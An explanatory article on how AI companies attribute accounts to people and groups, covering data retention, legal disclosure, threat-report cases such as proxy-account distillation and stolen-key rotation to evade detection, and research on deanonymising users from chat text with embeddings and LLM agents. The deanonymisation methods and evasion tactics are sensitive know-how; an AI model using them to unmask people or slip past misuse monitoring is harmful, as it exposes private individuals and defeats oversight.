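# When AI companies identify their own users from conversation data

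## What does it mean for an AI company to identify one of its own users?

When people use a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the company that runs it records their conversations and, in most cases, details that point to a real person. Identifying a user means working out from these records which person or organisation is behind an account. Investigators call the resulting judgement an attribution. Companies identify users when they investigate misuse, when police or courts demand data, and sometimes when they fear that a user is about to hurt someone.

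In an invented case, a woman opens a paid chatbot account under the nickname Heron. She pays with her own bank card and logs in most evenings from home. Over a few months she asks for help with a letter to her landlord and with the staff rota at the veterinary clinic where she works. Anyone who sees her profile sees only the nickname, but the company also has her card number, her IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and a set of chats that probably fit only one employee of one clinic.

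### What the company holds

Heron's record has two parts, which the law treats differently. Content data is what she typed or uploaded and what the model answered. Non-content data is account and technical information, such as her email address, payment details and login times. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* makes the same distinction, classifying names, email addresses and transaction histories as non-content and the text or files that users input and the model outputs as content.

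Even when a user goes by a nickname, an AI company can hold a lot of information about them besides their conversations. According to OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), the company collects date of birth, device identifiers, browser settings, time zone and a rough location inferred from the IP address. A user who connects their phone's address book also uploads the details of people who may never have used ChatGPT. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists largely the same categories. Google can draw on more, because a Gemini user often has a long-standing Google Account. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the company may get a user's general location from the home or work address in that account, and its mobile apps can collect contacts and call logs.

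Some companies go further and check identity documents. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, certain users must show a passport or another government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, an outside verification firm, holds the images. Anthropic keeps no copies but can view the verification records on Persona's platform, and they can be obtained through a valid legal demand.

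How much identifying information a company has about a user depends on how that person accesses the model. A free account may have no payment card attached, though OpenAI still collects contact details and, for people on its Free and Go plans, a history of the ads they viewed. A paid account adds a billing record, which usually leads to a bank that has checked the customer's identity.

Administrators of a ChatGPT business account can read what staff type, so an employee can lose her anonymity at work without the AI company telling anyone outside. Even if someone signs up on their own, OpenAI may tell their employer that the account exists if they used a work email address. Anthropic asks government agencies to send their requests to the business customer first where they can.

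Other firms' software sends prompts to a model through an API (application programming interface). Here the AI company's customer is the software developer, and the company may not know who is typing. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for developers, recommends but does not require attaching a "safety identifier" to each request. The identifier is a hash, a string of characters that a program computes from a username or email address. The same user always gets the same string, so OpenAI can see that several suspicious prompts came from one user without learning who it was. If the violation is clear enough, OpenAI can block that identifier from its models. To identify the person, an investigator would normally have to ask the developer. But if the developer computed the hash without adding a secret value, anyone who already suspects a particular email address can hash it the same way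 and compare the two strings.

A reseller may also stand between the AI company and the user. Vercel, a cloud company, runs a gateway through which developers reach models from several AI companies. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026) describes how the gateway passes the same kind of opaque identifier on to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. Anthropic keeps prompts to its most capable models for a period, but when a customer reaches those models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the retained data stays with Amazon or Google, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). Police who wanted that text would probably need to serve their legal demand on the cloud provider.

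An anonymising proxy is an intermediary that people use to hide their identity. It forwards their prompts under its own credentials and strips out the IP address and other identifying details, but the AI company can still read the prompts. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this gap in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* If Heron used a proxy, the AI company would no longer see her card number or home connection, but it would still see the rota with the clinic's name on it.

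### Looking up, inferring and attributing

"Unmasking" a user can mean three different things, and they rest on different evidence.

The simplest form of identification is looking up a name that is already on file. An employee with the right access opens Heron's billing record and reads the name on the card. The company then knows who pays for the account, who is usually but not always the person typing. Looking up whatever name the user or the bank supplied for an account is much easier than finding an account from a name. OpenAI (2026) warns parties to civil lawsuits that it may be unable to find an account from only a name, an IP address, a street address or a phone number, and gives an email address as an example of what would help.

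Inferring an identity from conversations is different from looking it up. Suppose Heron had paid with a gift card and hidden her IP address. The company would have no name to look up, but she would still have mentioned a clinic, a landlord and a colleague in her chats, and somebody could compare those facts with a staff page. A computer can also compare the anonymous text with conversations whose author the company already knows. Linking anonymous text to a known person or account in this way is called re-identification. It produces a best guess that may be wrong, whereas a lookup returns an entry in a database.

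OpenAI promises not to re-identify data from which it has removed identifying details, "unless required by law". The exception implies that re-identification may be possible and that a legal duty could override the promise.

Attributing an account to a group, a company or a state is different from identifying the person who uses it. An investigator may conclude that dozens of accounts are used on behalf of one intelligence service without learning the name of anyone who used them. Similarly, a correct name on a billing record does not show whom that person works for. Evidence of affiliation tends to come from patterns across many accounts or requests. Anthropic gives this as a reason for keeping business customers' prompts, saying that its automated classifiers can detect state-sponsored espionage and data-extortion campaigns only by analyzing many requests together.

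A statement that a company "identified" a user is incomplete unless it specifies which of these the company did. The same name could end up on a police report because the card belongs to that woman or because the writing resembles hers, and these two grounds deserve very different degrees of trust.

### How an identity leaves the company

A company can know who a user is without telling anyone, and may only close the account. If it does disclose the user's identity, it does so through a referral, legal process or publication.

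A referral is a report about a user that the company sends to the police on its own initiative. The terms that users accept give companies broad discretion to make referrals. OpenAI's privacy policy reserves the right to share personal data with authorities, "industry peers" or other third parties, in compliance with the law, if the company determines "in our sole discretion" that someone has violated its terms, its policies or the law. The policy lists protecting public safety as a separate ground. The policy is the company's own text, so it cannot authorise disclosures that a statute forbids.

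US law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, which distinguishes these reports from voluntary referrals. Providers send the reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearinghouse that passes them to police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for January to June 2026.

Legal process is a formal demand for data, most commonly a subpoena, a court order or a search warrant. A subpoena is a demand for records or testimony, which a prosecutor, lawyer or court clerk can often issue without a judge reviewing it first. A court order is a judge's instruction, in this setting to hand over particular records. A search warrant is a judge's permission to search for evidence of a crime. To get one in the United States, police must show probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the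 evidence is there.

Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), US authorities can obtain non-content data with any of the three instruments, but need a warrant or its equivalent for content. Microsoft likewise requires a subpoena for non-content data and a warrant for content. A detective with a subpoena could therefore learn Heron's name, but would need a judge's approval to read about the clinic. Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland contract with OpenAI's Irish company, which requires Irish authorities to bring a judicially authorised order. In both places, OpenAI tells the user before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids notice or the circumstances are exceptional.

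Emergency disclosure falls between referral and legal process. The police request data without a court order, and the company may choose to release it if it believes someone's life or physical safety is in danger. OpenAI asks officers to describe the emergency, explain why there is no time to obtain legal process, and show how the data would help avert the harm.

Private parties can also use legal process. A husband in a divorce case or a firm suing a former employee may serve OpenAI with a civil subpoena, although OpenAI may object if they have not first tried to get the chats from the other side.

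An AI company can make an attribution public in a threat report, which describes misuse the company found and who it believes was responsible. Companies more often attribute the misuse to a group or a country than to a named individual. No judge reviews the claim before publication, and readers usually cannot see the account data behind it.

### Retention, deletion and encryption

A company cannot hand over data it no longer has or cannot read, so its storage periods often determine what it can disclose in a referral or in response to a warrant. The main sources on these periods are OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and developer documentation, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* for consumers and *How long do you store my organization's data?* for businesses, and Google's privacy notice.

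| Service | Ordinary term | What can last longer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved chats (OpenAI) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Chats that OpenAI must keep for security or legal reasons; de-identified copies |
| ChatGPT, temporary chats (OpenAI) | Up to 30 days | Chats that the user decides to save |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max (Anthropic) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Flagged chats, up to 2 years; de-identified training data, up to 5 years |
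| Gemini, saved chats (Google) | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Chats that human reviewers have read, up to 3 years |
| Gemini, temporary chats (Google) | 72 hours | Chats that accompany feedback, up to 3 years |
| OpenAI API (OpenAI) | Abuse-monitoring logs, up to 30 days | Conversations that a developer stores, until the developer deletes them |
| Anthropic API (Anthropic) | Up to 30 days | Flagged prompts and answers, up to 2 years |

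If Heron never deletes anything, OpenAI keeps her ChatGPT history indefinitely. If she deletes a chat, it disappears from her screen at once, but the company may still have it for up to a month. If police learn of the chat in that month, they can send a preservation request, and OpenAI will then hold the data for 90 days while they seek a warrant, and for another 90 if they ask again. Litigation can suspend deletion on a far larger scale. In 2025, a court order in the New York Times's lawsuit made OpenAI keep even deleted consumer chats. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says this obligation ended on 26 September of that year.

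Users can rely least on deletion for the chats most likely to bring them to the attention of the police. Anthropic says that when its automated systems flag a conversation from a consumer account as a violation, it may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. The company could therefore still hold a score marking a user as suspicious after deleting the conversation that led to it. OpenAI may also keep the data of banned accounts after deletion, and gives no fixed time limit.

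One part of the record can also outlast the other. OpenAI may keep Heron's payment records for accounting after she erases her chats, so it would still have her name but not her conversations. With de-identified training copies, nobody can look up the author in the account database, but the text may still contain clues to who wrote it.

Encryption limits what a company can disclose only if the company lacks the key. In its *Data governance and compliance* guide, OpenAI promises business customers encryption "at rest and in transit", which protects data against thieves and eavesdroppers. This encryption does not by itself stop OpenAI from reading a chat and handing it over under a warrant.

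Zero data retention goes further. OpenAI offers it to approved API customers and does not keep their prompts or answers after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a related option in which OpenAI stores the content but only the customer controls the encryption keys. Automated systems can still check the content for misuse and send OpenAI's staff an alert that gives the category and severity but not the text. OpenAI makes an exception for images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse, which it keeps for manual review.

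Zero data retention arrangements have become harder to rely on as models have grown more capable. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its Mythos-class models, even for organisations that otherwise have zero data retention. OpenAI still offers zero data retention for its frontier models, but may withdraw it for particular customers and models where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. After notifying the customer in writing, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it.

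## How do AI companies work out who is behind an account?

An investigation usually starts when software flags a conversation as suspicious. An employee reads it, and in the more serious cases investigators try to find out who is responsible. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a web page about the team that investigates misuse of Claude, lists six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. The team attempts attribution only "where the evidence allows", so Anthropic can ban an account without learning who used it.

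### Flagging and human review

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for users who may be planning violence. Automated systems scan what people write and how they use their accounts. Some of these systems are classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as threats and harmless remarks. Others are reasoning models, language models that work through a problem in steps before answering, so they can consider more context. Hash matching compares the hash of an uploaded file with those of known harmful files, so it cannot catch new material. Blocklists list items, such as particular terms or web addresses, that trigger a flag whenever they appear.

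A flag means only that a text resembles a threat or that a file matches a known file. It doesn't show what the user intends, so trained staff at OpenAI read flagged conversations in context. Suppose Heron, the invented clinic worker, asks how much of a sedative would kill a large dog. A classifier might flag the question. A reviewer who can see months of her chats about a veterinary clinic would probably dismiss it, but those chats would also show the reviewer where she works.

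Reviewers at OpenAI can dismiss a case, give it low priority, find a violation or pass it on for closer review. If the violation justifies a ban, the company disables the account, may ban the same user's other accounts, and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. The last two steps require OpenAI to decide which accounts belong to the same person. Users can appeal against a ban.

OpenAI investigates a small subset of cases in more depth, using structured criteria to assess the risk. It notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others.

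### Investigating across accounts

Reading one conversation closely is often not enough to work out who is behind an account. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a network of fake dating apps in which Claude played the part of people looking for a partner, sending about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The operator's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play app. Investigators could recognise the fraud only by looking at the whole operation, including documentation showing that the developers had designed the apps to deceive app-store reviewers.

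Investigators look for such an operation by checking what separate accounts have in common. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes accounts that shared payment methods, sent requests in identical patterns and coordinated their timing. Any one of these could be a coincidence, since colleagues may share a company card and thousands of strangers may copy the same prompt from a website. A common operator becomes much more likely when several of these signals appear together across hundreds of accounts.

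The first lead may also come from outside the company. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) covers North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false pretences. Anthropic found many of the accounts through public reporting and then found more with information from private partners. In cases like this, the outside source has already done part of the attribution, and the AI company checks whether any of its own accounts match the source's information.

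Investigators also have to check whether the account holder is the person using the account. Software that connects to a model through an API identifies itself with a key, a secret string that works like a password. According to Anthropic, one French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist's tool switched between keys so that its requests blended in with those of the rightful owners. Looking up the customer behind one of these keys would have identified a victim of the theft.

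Sometimes the company requires the user to prove their identity. Anthropic's systems can do this when the company detects signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from a country where it is not offered. Anthropic bans accounts that fail the check, so it can ban an account without establishing who was using it.

### Bans and disclosure

After a ban, the company decides whom to tell and how much. In the dating-app case, Anthropic published web domains, an IP address and app names so that others could look for the same operation. It privately gave Apple and Google further details, including the publisher identities behind the apps. It also shared findings with other AI companies whose models the operator had used. Anthropic can therefore pass a banned user's details to that user's other suppliers, including its own competitors, without being asked.

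The case may also change what the software flags next. After a criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, Anthropic began building a classifier for that type of activity. The software may flag later users because they behave like someone the company has already banned.

### The evidence in three cases

OpenAI's phishing case from October 2025 is unusual because one piece of evidence ties an account directly to activity elsewhere. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose users worked on malware and drafted phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files. Somebody had registered at least one of the accounts with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

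An email address is good evidence because normally only someone with access to the inbox can use it. Here the address links the person who opened the account to a known phishing operation, but it does not link that operation to a government. It also covers "at least one" account, so OpenAI needed other evidence for the rest of the cluster.

OpenAI's other evidence was less direct. Some of the code that users worked on with ChatGPT shared details with malware that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had already described. This supports a link to the known hacking groups, although outsiders can imitate malware once researchers have published a description. The users wrote in Chinese, among other languages, and their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. The targets help to show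 whose interests the hackers served, but either a state agency or a contractor hoping to sell it information might choose them.

The case therefore contains two attributions. The link between the accounts and the reported hacking groups is fairly strong, but the one between the hackers and Chinese intelligence is weaker. OpenAI accordingly says only that the activity showed "hallmarks consistent with" operations that serve China's intelligence requirements.

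In a case that OpenAI published in February 2026, the key evidence came from what a user submitted to ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), the user asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user also asked it to edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations against opponents in China and abroad. OpenAI concluded that Chinese law enforcement was running a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent.

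Status reports can reveal what an organisation has done, what it plans and how it describes itself to superiors, none of which appears in billing records. Investigators can also check whether the events in a report happened, for example by looking for the fake posts it describes about a particular dissident in a particular week. Finding the posts would show that the report's author knew about the operation and, if nobody had yet exposed it, was probably close to it. Investigators still wouldn't know whether the user was a police officer, a contractor or an assistant who edited documents for either. The author may also have exaggerated the operation's successes, so confirming a few events would not prove that the whole programme happened as described.

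The third case, from Anthropic's September 2026 report, concerns an actor the company calls GTG-20006. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's internal label for people or groups it has observed misusing AI, which it can assign before it knows who they are. In this case, Anthropic writes that its attribution is "consistent with public reporting" that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard. Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

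Anthropic bases its judgement on language, methods and targets. One operator spoke Russian and used an online handle that Anthropic published. The actor targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. It copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and spent several days reverse-engineering a drone's vision software. It also hijacked the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. To reach some victims, it tampered with hotel Wi-Fi and sent guests to servers that delivered malware, a method Microsoft had described in July 2026.

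The actor's focus on Ukraine makes a Russian intelligence service a natural suspect. A few targets fit less neatly, including a technology authority in North Africa from which the actor stole more than 300,000 national identity records. The actor's skill is weak evidence of who they are, because AI now lets small groups do work that once took a well-funded team. Anthropic writes in the same report that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation.

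The reference to public reporting makes the evidence harder to weigh. Anthropic could see the operator planning attacks and rewriting malware, which outside security firms normally cannot. Its agreement with earlier reports would be independent confirmation if it had reached the Russian attribution from its own records alone, but adds much less if those reports led it there. Anthropic does not explain how much each contributed, so its report can't be treated as independent confirmation.

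### What the wording commits a company to

Companies use phrases that express different degrees of certainty about who was responsible, and rarely say outright that a government or group did something. Journalists often replace these phrases with their own.

| Wording | Example | What it commits the writer to |
|---|---|---|
| "overlapped with" | OpenAI on the phishing accounts and known hacking groups | Some of the same evidence appears in both places. The people may be different. |
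| "consistent with" | Anthropic on GTG-20006 and Midnight Blizzard | The evidence fits this explanation. It may fit others too. |
| "linked to", "associated with" | Press accounts of OpenAI's February case | There is some connection. It could be employment, a contract or something looser. |
| "likely" | Anthropic on where a group of hackers lived | The writer thinks this more probable than not. |
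| "with high confidence" | Anthropic on rival AI companies | The writer considers the evidence strong and will look plainly wrong if someone else was responsible. |

"Linked to" is probably the easiest of these to misread. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts "linked to Chinese law enforcement". The phrase would be accurate even if a private firm working for the police held the accounts, but a hurried reader may assume that police officers held them.

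If a company writes that an operation "likely originated in China", it is giving a probable location but not saying whether a ministry, a marketing firm or a private individual ran it.

The strength of the wording can also vary within one report. Anthropic titles its section on GTG-20006 "Russian espionage", but in the text it describes the methods and targets as "consistent with" espionage connected to the Russian state. Readers who see only the heading will take away a stronger claim than Anthropic makes in the text.

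Anthropic attaches no percentage to the phrase "high confidence", and two companies could use it for quite different amounts of evidence. It helps to check which claim the phrase applies to, because a company may be very confident that one operator controls a hundred accounts and much less confident about who that operator is.

### Whom the reports name

Threat reports usually name companies, products, hacking groups and online aliases, but they tend to describe individuals by role, place or language. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) gives several examples from Anthropic's September report. In one, Anthropic described a subscriber only as a consultant in Bamako who worked with Mali's state intelligence service, but named the surveillance platform the consultant was building, which monitored about 25 million SIM cards.

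Anthropic disclosed less about its biology cases. It described five in which scientists used its models for work that could support biological weapons, but withheld the scientists' institutions and countries and the biological agents involved. It did not claim that the scientists meant any harm. Correctly naming a scientist would have been especially damaging, because readers might have inferred a harmful intention that Anthropic had not found.

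A person can be identifiable even when a report leaves out their name. In a case it calls GTG-10007, Anthropic investigated Chinese-speaking hackers who had targeted about fifty organisations. It identified two of them as undergraduates and left out their names, but it published the city where the group probably lived, the school within the university where the two studied, and one student's past internship and current job search. Classmates could probably work out who that student was. If Anthropic was mistaken, a student could face suspicion without seeing the evidence.

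Anthropic seems to know more about these two people than about any employer behind them. It calls the operation espionage and says part of it collected material in line with state intelligence priorities. Yet the hackers aimed all their hands-on break-ins at victims inside China, which would be unexpected for a team working only for Chinese foreign intelligence. The student who was looking for work had applied to a security company for a job in offensive hacking.

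### Accusing a competitor

In September 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, of secretly passing its customers' requests to Claude. According to Anthropic, customers thought Kimi was answering them, but they were reading Claude's replies. Over ten days, Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot also saved some of the exchanges and used them for distillation, which means training one model on the output of another.

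If the requests were spread evenly, each account sent five or six a day, no more than an ordinary user might send. This helps explain why Anthropic tries to attribute whole networks to an organisation instead of judging each account separately.

Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns in this part of the report to particular companies "with high confidence". It says it uses metadata (technical information that accompanies a request) and signs of irregular activity to find accounts in proxy networks, but it does not explain which records tie these 5,380 accounts to Moonshot. It describes some of the relayed requests, including one in which a user uploaded surveillance footage of a single person in Chengdu, but these examples do not show how Anthropic traced the requests to Moonshot.

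Anthropic had published more specific evidence in February, when it accused Moonshot of an earlier campaign and said that request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This could be strong evidence if the metadata contained, for example, an unusual username that an employee also used in public, but it would be weaker if the match was a common name or a job title. Anthropic did not reveal what matched. The February campaign also involved hundreds of accounts, not thousands, so the match does not necessarily apply to the network that Anthropic described in September.

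Proxy networks make it harder to tell who is behind an account, because many customers can share one network. In February Anthropic described a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests. In September it found that accounts serving Alibaba had also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The figure of 5,380 is therefore best read as the size of the network that Moonshot allegedly used. Moonshot may not have opened those accounts, and some of their traffic may have come from other customers.

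Alternatively, a middleman could have sold access to "Kimi" and supplied Claude without Moonshot's knowledge. The September report describes the reverse fraud, in which a reseller advertised Claude but sent customers' requests to a different model. Anthropic's claim that Moonshot itself built a system to extract Claude's reasoning from the saved exchanges counts against the middleman explanation, but only Anthropic has the records behind that claim.

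Moonshot has not given a detailed public answer. It had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In September it declined to comment to Bloomberg, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site. Before Anthropic published its September report, China's Commerce Ministry had called similar accusations from US security agencies groundless. A company may stay silent for legal or political reasons, so Moonshot's refusal to comment is not an admission.

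Anthropic is the main witness and an interested party. It competes with Moonshot and was the supplier whose terms Moonshot allegedly broke. It also has a political interest, because it supports restricting exports of advanced chips. Its February post argued that distillation makes Chinese companies look more innovative than they are and "reinforces the rationale" for those restrictions. As 林 notes, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Bloomberg that the company uses distillation to improve its own models; its complaint is that Moonshot lacked permission.

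The accusation could be true despite these interests. Only the company that runs Claude can see the requests sent to it, so any first-hand witness would have a stake in the matter. The report also embarrasses Anthropic, because it shows that thousands of fake accounts got past its controls. The claims are specific enough to check, since Moonshot's server records should show whether Kimi's customers received answers from Kimi.

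No outsider is known to have examined the evidence behind the accusation. Anthropic said in February that industry partners had corroborated some of its attributions, but did not say whether Moonshot's was among them. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 researchers criticised a separate US government accusation against Moonshot for its lack of evidence. Anthropic has supplied far more detail than the government did, but its case against Moonshot is still a plausible allegation by a rival.

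China's internet regulator may be able to test Anthropic's attribution, because it could demand server records that Anthropic cannot see. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the regulator is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over user data that may have reached Anthropic. Alibaba's larger distillation campaign is not the focus of the inquiry, according to Stan (2026) in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*. The regulator has its own interests, however, and may never publish its findings.

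## How reliably can a person be identified from the text of their chats?

AI companies' investigators rely heavily on payment cards, email addresses and login records. If a user hides all of these, the company still has the text. Recent experiments show that text alone can identify some people, mainly those who have already written a lot under a known name or account. In the larger tests, most ordinary users were not identified. A method can correctly identify many people and still be wrong most of the times it names someone.

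### Matching anonymous prompts to known accounts

Pham and colleagues ran the experiment closest to an AI company's position. They imagine a company that has stored the chats of its registered users. Some of these users start sending prompts through an anonymising proxy, and so do strangers who never had an account. The company sees only the text of these prompts and tries to work out who wrote each one.

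The researchers used two collections of real conversations. After cleaning, WildChat contained 172,509 conversations that 25,357 users had with OpenAI's models. SWE-Chat contained 3,989 conversations between 146 programmers and AI coding agents, mainly Claude Code. People type little in such chats. The median WildChat conversation has 45 words from the user, compared with 510 words in the median article of a news collection often used for authorship research.

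The researchers turned each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. They used Google's Gemini Embedding 2, which produces 3,072 numbers per text. These numbers work like coordinates, so two chats about a veterinary clinic's staff rota would lie close together, and a chat about tax law would lie far away. The simplest way to guess who wrote an anonymous conversation is to find the nearest conversation with a known author and pick that author. If Heron, the invented clinic worker, asked about next week's rota through a proxy, the nearest stored chat might be the one about last month's rota in her own account.

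Even a stranger's conversation has a nearest neighbour, so the method needs a cut-off to avoid naming anyone when the best match is too weak. Researchers call this open-set matching, because the true author may be outside the set of known users. Two rates measure how well the method works, and a looser cut-off raises both. The detection rate is the share of known users whom the method correctly links to their account in at least one conversation. The false acceptance rate is the share of strangers whom it wrongly links to a known user at least once.

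To imitate users who all switch to a proxy on the same day, the researchers sorted the conversations by date, treated the newest quarter of them as anonymous, and drew the known conversations from the rest. At a 10% false acceptance rate, their methods identified about 50–75% of the known SWE-Chat users and up to about 10% of the known WildChat users. Random guessing identified no more than 5% and 1%, respectively.

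The SWE-Chat figure comes from only about 30 known users, so each person counts for more than three percentage points. There were also little more than a hundred strangers at most. These programmers were probably easy to identify, since they had about 27 conversations each and people often return to the same software project. The researchers removed file paths, web addresses, usernames and project names, but a project can still be recognisable from the work itself.

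The WildChat tests had between 500 and 1,500 known users, which makes the lower figure more reliable. But nobody knows for certain who these users were. The researchers treated each combination of a scrambled IP address and certain browser details as one person. Someone who changed devices would count as two people, which lowers the measured success. Two colleagues with the same connection and browser settings could count as one person, and a link between their chats would then wrongly count as a correct match.

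Older records worked less well, presumably because people's topics and habits change. Adding more history did not reliably help, because it also added people who could be mistaken for the true author.

A company could also group anonymous chats by author without knowing any names. This would let an investigator combine details from different chats, since one may mention a city and another an employer. The researchers' methods scored about 0.4–0.6, against 0.1–0.3 for simple baselines, on a scale where 1 means each group contains all of one author's chats and nobody else's. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) reports a smaller test in which GPT-5.4 mini picked the conversation by the same user out of four 44% of the time, against 25% by chance.

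### False links among strangers

The effect of a 10% false acceptance rate depends on how many strangers there are. Suppose 10,000 people use a proxy. The company knows the accounts of 1,000 of them, and the other 9,000 are strangers. With a 10% detection rate, the company correctly identifies 100 of the known users. With a 10% false acceptance rate, it also links 900 strangers to accounts that are not theirs, so about nine in ten of the people it links are strangers.

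Precision, the share of a method's identifications that are correct, is 10% here. Recall, the share of identifiable people whom the method correctly identifies, is also 10%. The table shows how precision changes when the numbers are different. It leaves out known users whom the method links to the wrong known account, so true precision would be somewhat lower.

| Known users | Strangers | Detection rate | False acceptance rate | Correct links | Wrong links | Precision |
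|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% | 10% | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 60% | 10% | 600 | 900 | 40% |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% | 0.1% | 100 | 9 | 92% |

If nine in ten proxy users were strangers, most links would be wrong even with a detection rate like that of SWE-Chat. If only one in ten were strangers, even a method with a 10% detection rate would be right nine times in ten. A company may have no way of knowing what proportion are strangers. A far stricter cut-off could solve the problem, but in practice it would also lower the detection rate.

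### Linking accounts across websites

Better methods can avoid many false matches by giving no answer when they are uncertain. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that starts with a language model extracting facts about the author, such as job, city and interests. Embeddings are then used to shortlist people with similar profiles. A reasoning model compares the shortlist with the anonymous profile and picks one person or nobody. Finally, the method ranks its answers by confidence, so that whoever runs it can discard the weak ones. It found up to 68% of the true matches while 90% of the matches it reported were correct. Older techniques found almost nobody at that level of precision.

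In one experiment, researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. With 1,000 candidate accounts, they correctly matched 68.3% of the profiles when 90% of the matches they proposed were correct. With 89,000 candidates, that share fell to 55.2% at the same precision, so the larger pool protected people only a little.

These people had linked the two accounts publicly themselves, and the researchers removed the links before the test. Someone who hides an account probably gives away less. Every LinkedIn profile also had a true match among the candidates, which removes the problem of strangers. Lermen and colleagues therefore worked out how precision changes when only some people have a match:

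Precision = πR / (πR + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people who have a true match, R is recall, M is the share of people with a true match whom the method links to the wrong person, and F is the false acceptance rate. If π, R and F are all 10% and M is zero, precision is 10%, as in the example of the 10,000 proxy users.

Lermen and colleagues split Reddit histories in two and estimated that, if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their method would still find about 9% of the matches, with 90% of its links correct. The data can hardly support this estimate. When matches are that rare, 90% precision allows only about one false link per million people without a match, and the researchers tested 5,000 such people. The estimate must therefore rest on a cut-off at which none of those 5,000 produced a false link. The true rate of false links could still plausibly be as high as one in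 1,700, in which case nearly all the links would be wrong.

Such searches succeed far more often when the searcher has samples of writing by known authors. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, asked an agent built on the older GPT-4.1 to list 20 possible authors of a news article. The list included the true author in 1.2% of cases when the agent used web search and the model's own knowledge, and in 78.1% when it had a database of journalists and their past articles. An AI company with years of chats from named customers is closer to the second situation.

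### The Anthropic interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work. An AI interviewer conducted them, and Anthropic removed some identifying details before publication. The transcripts are real people's conversations with an AI system, though they differ from ordinary chats. Several research teams have tried to identify the participants.

*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) reports the first attempt, which covered the 125 scientists in the collection. A model picked out the 24 transcripts that seemed to mention published work. An agent with web search then looked for the publications and rated its confidence in each match. Li manually checked the seven matches with the highest rating and accepted six. Each attempt to identify a scientist cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

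Six out of 24 is a quarter of the transcripts Li tried, but only about 5% of the scientists. Finding a publication also does not always identify the speaker, because a paper, unlike a dissertation, may have ten authors.

Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the public release of their transcripts and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li argues that participants may still have expected anonymity, because the interviewer told the general workforce group that nobody would attribute their answers to them personally.

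Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 of the scientists and judged that they had correctly identified nine. Their agent named two more people whose careers contradicted the transcripts in some ways. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) went through all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches, or 3.4%. None of these teams had a list of the participants' real names, so they could only check whether a match was convincing. Some convincing matches may be wrong, so the precision of these attempts is unknown.

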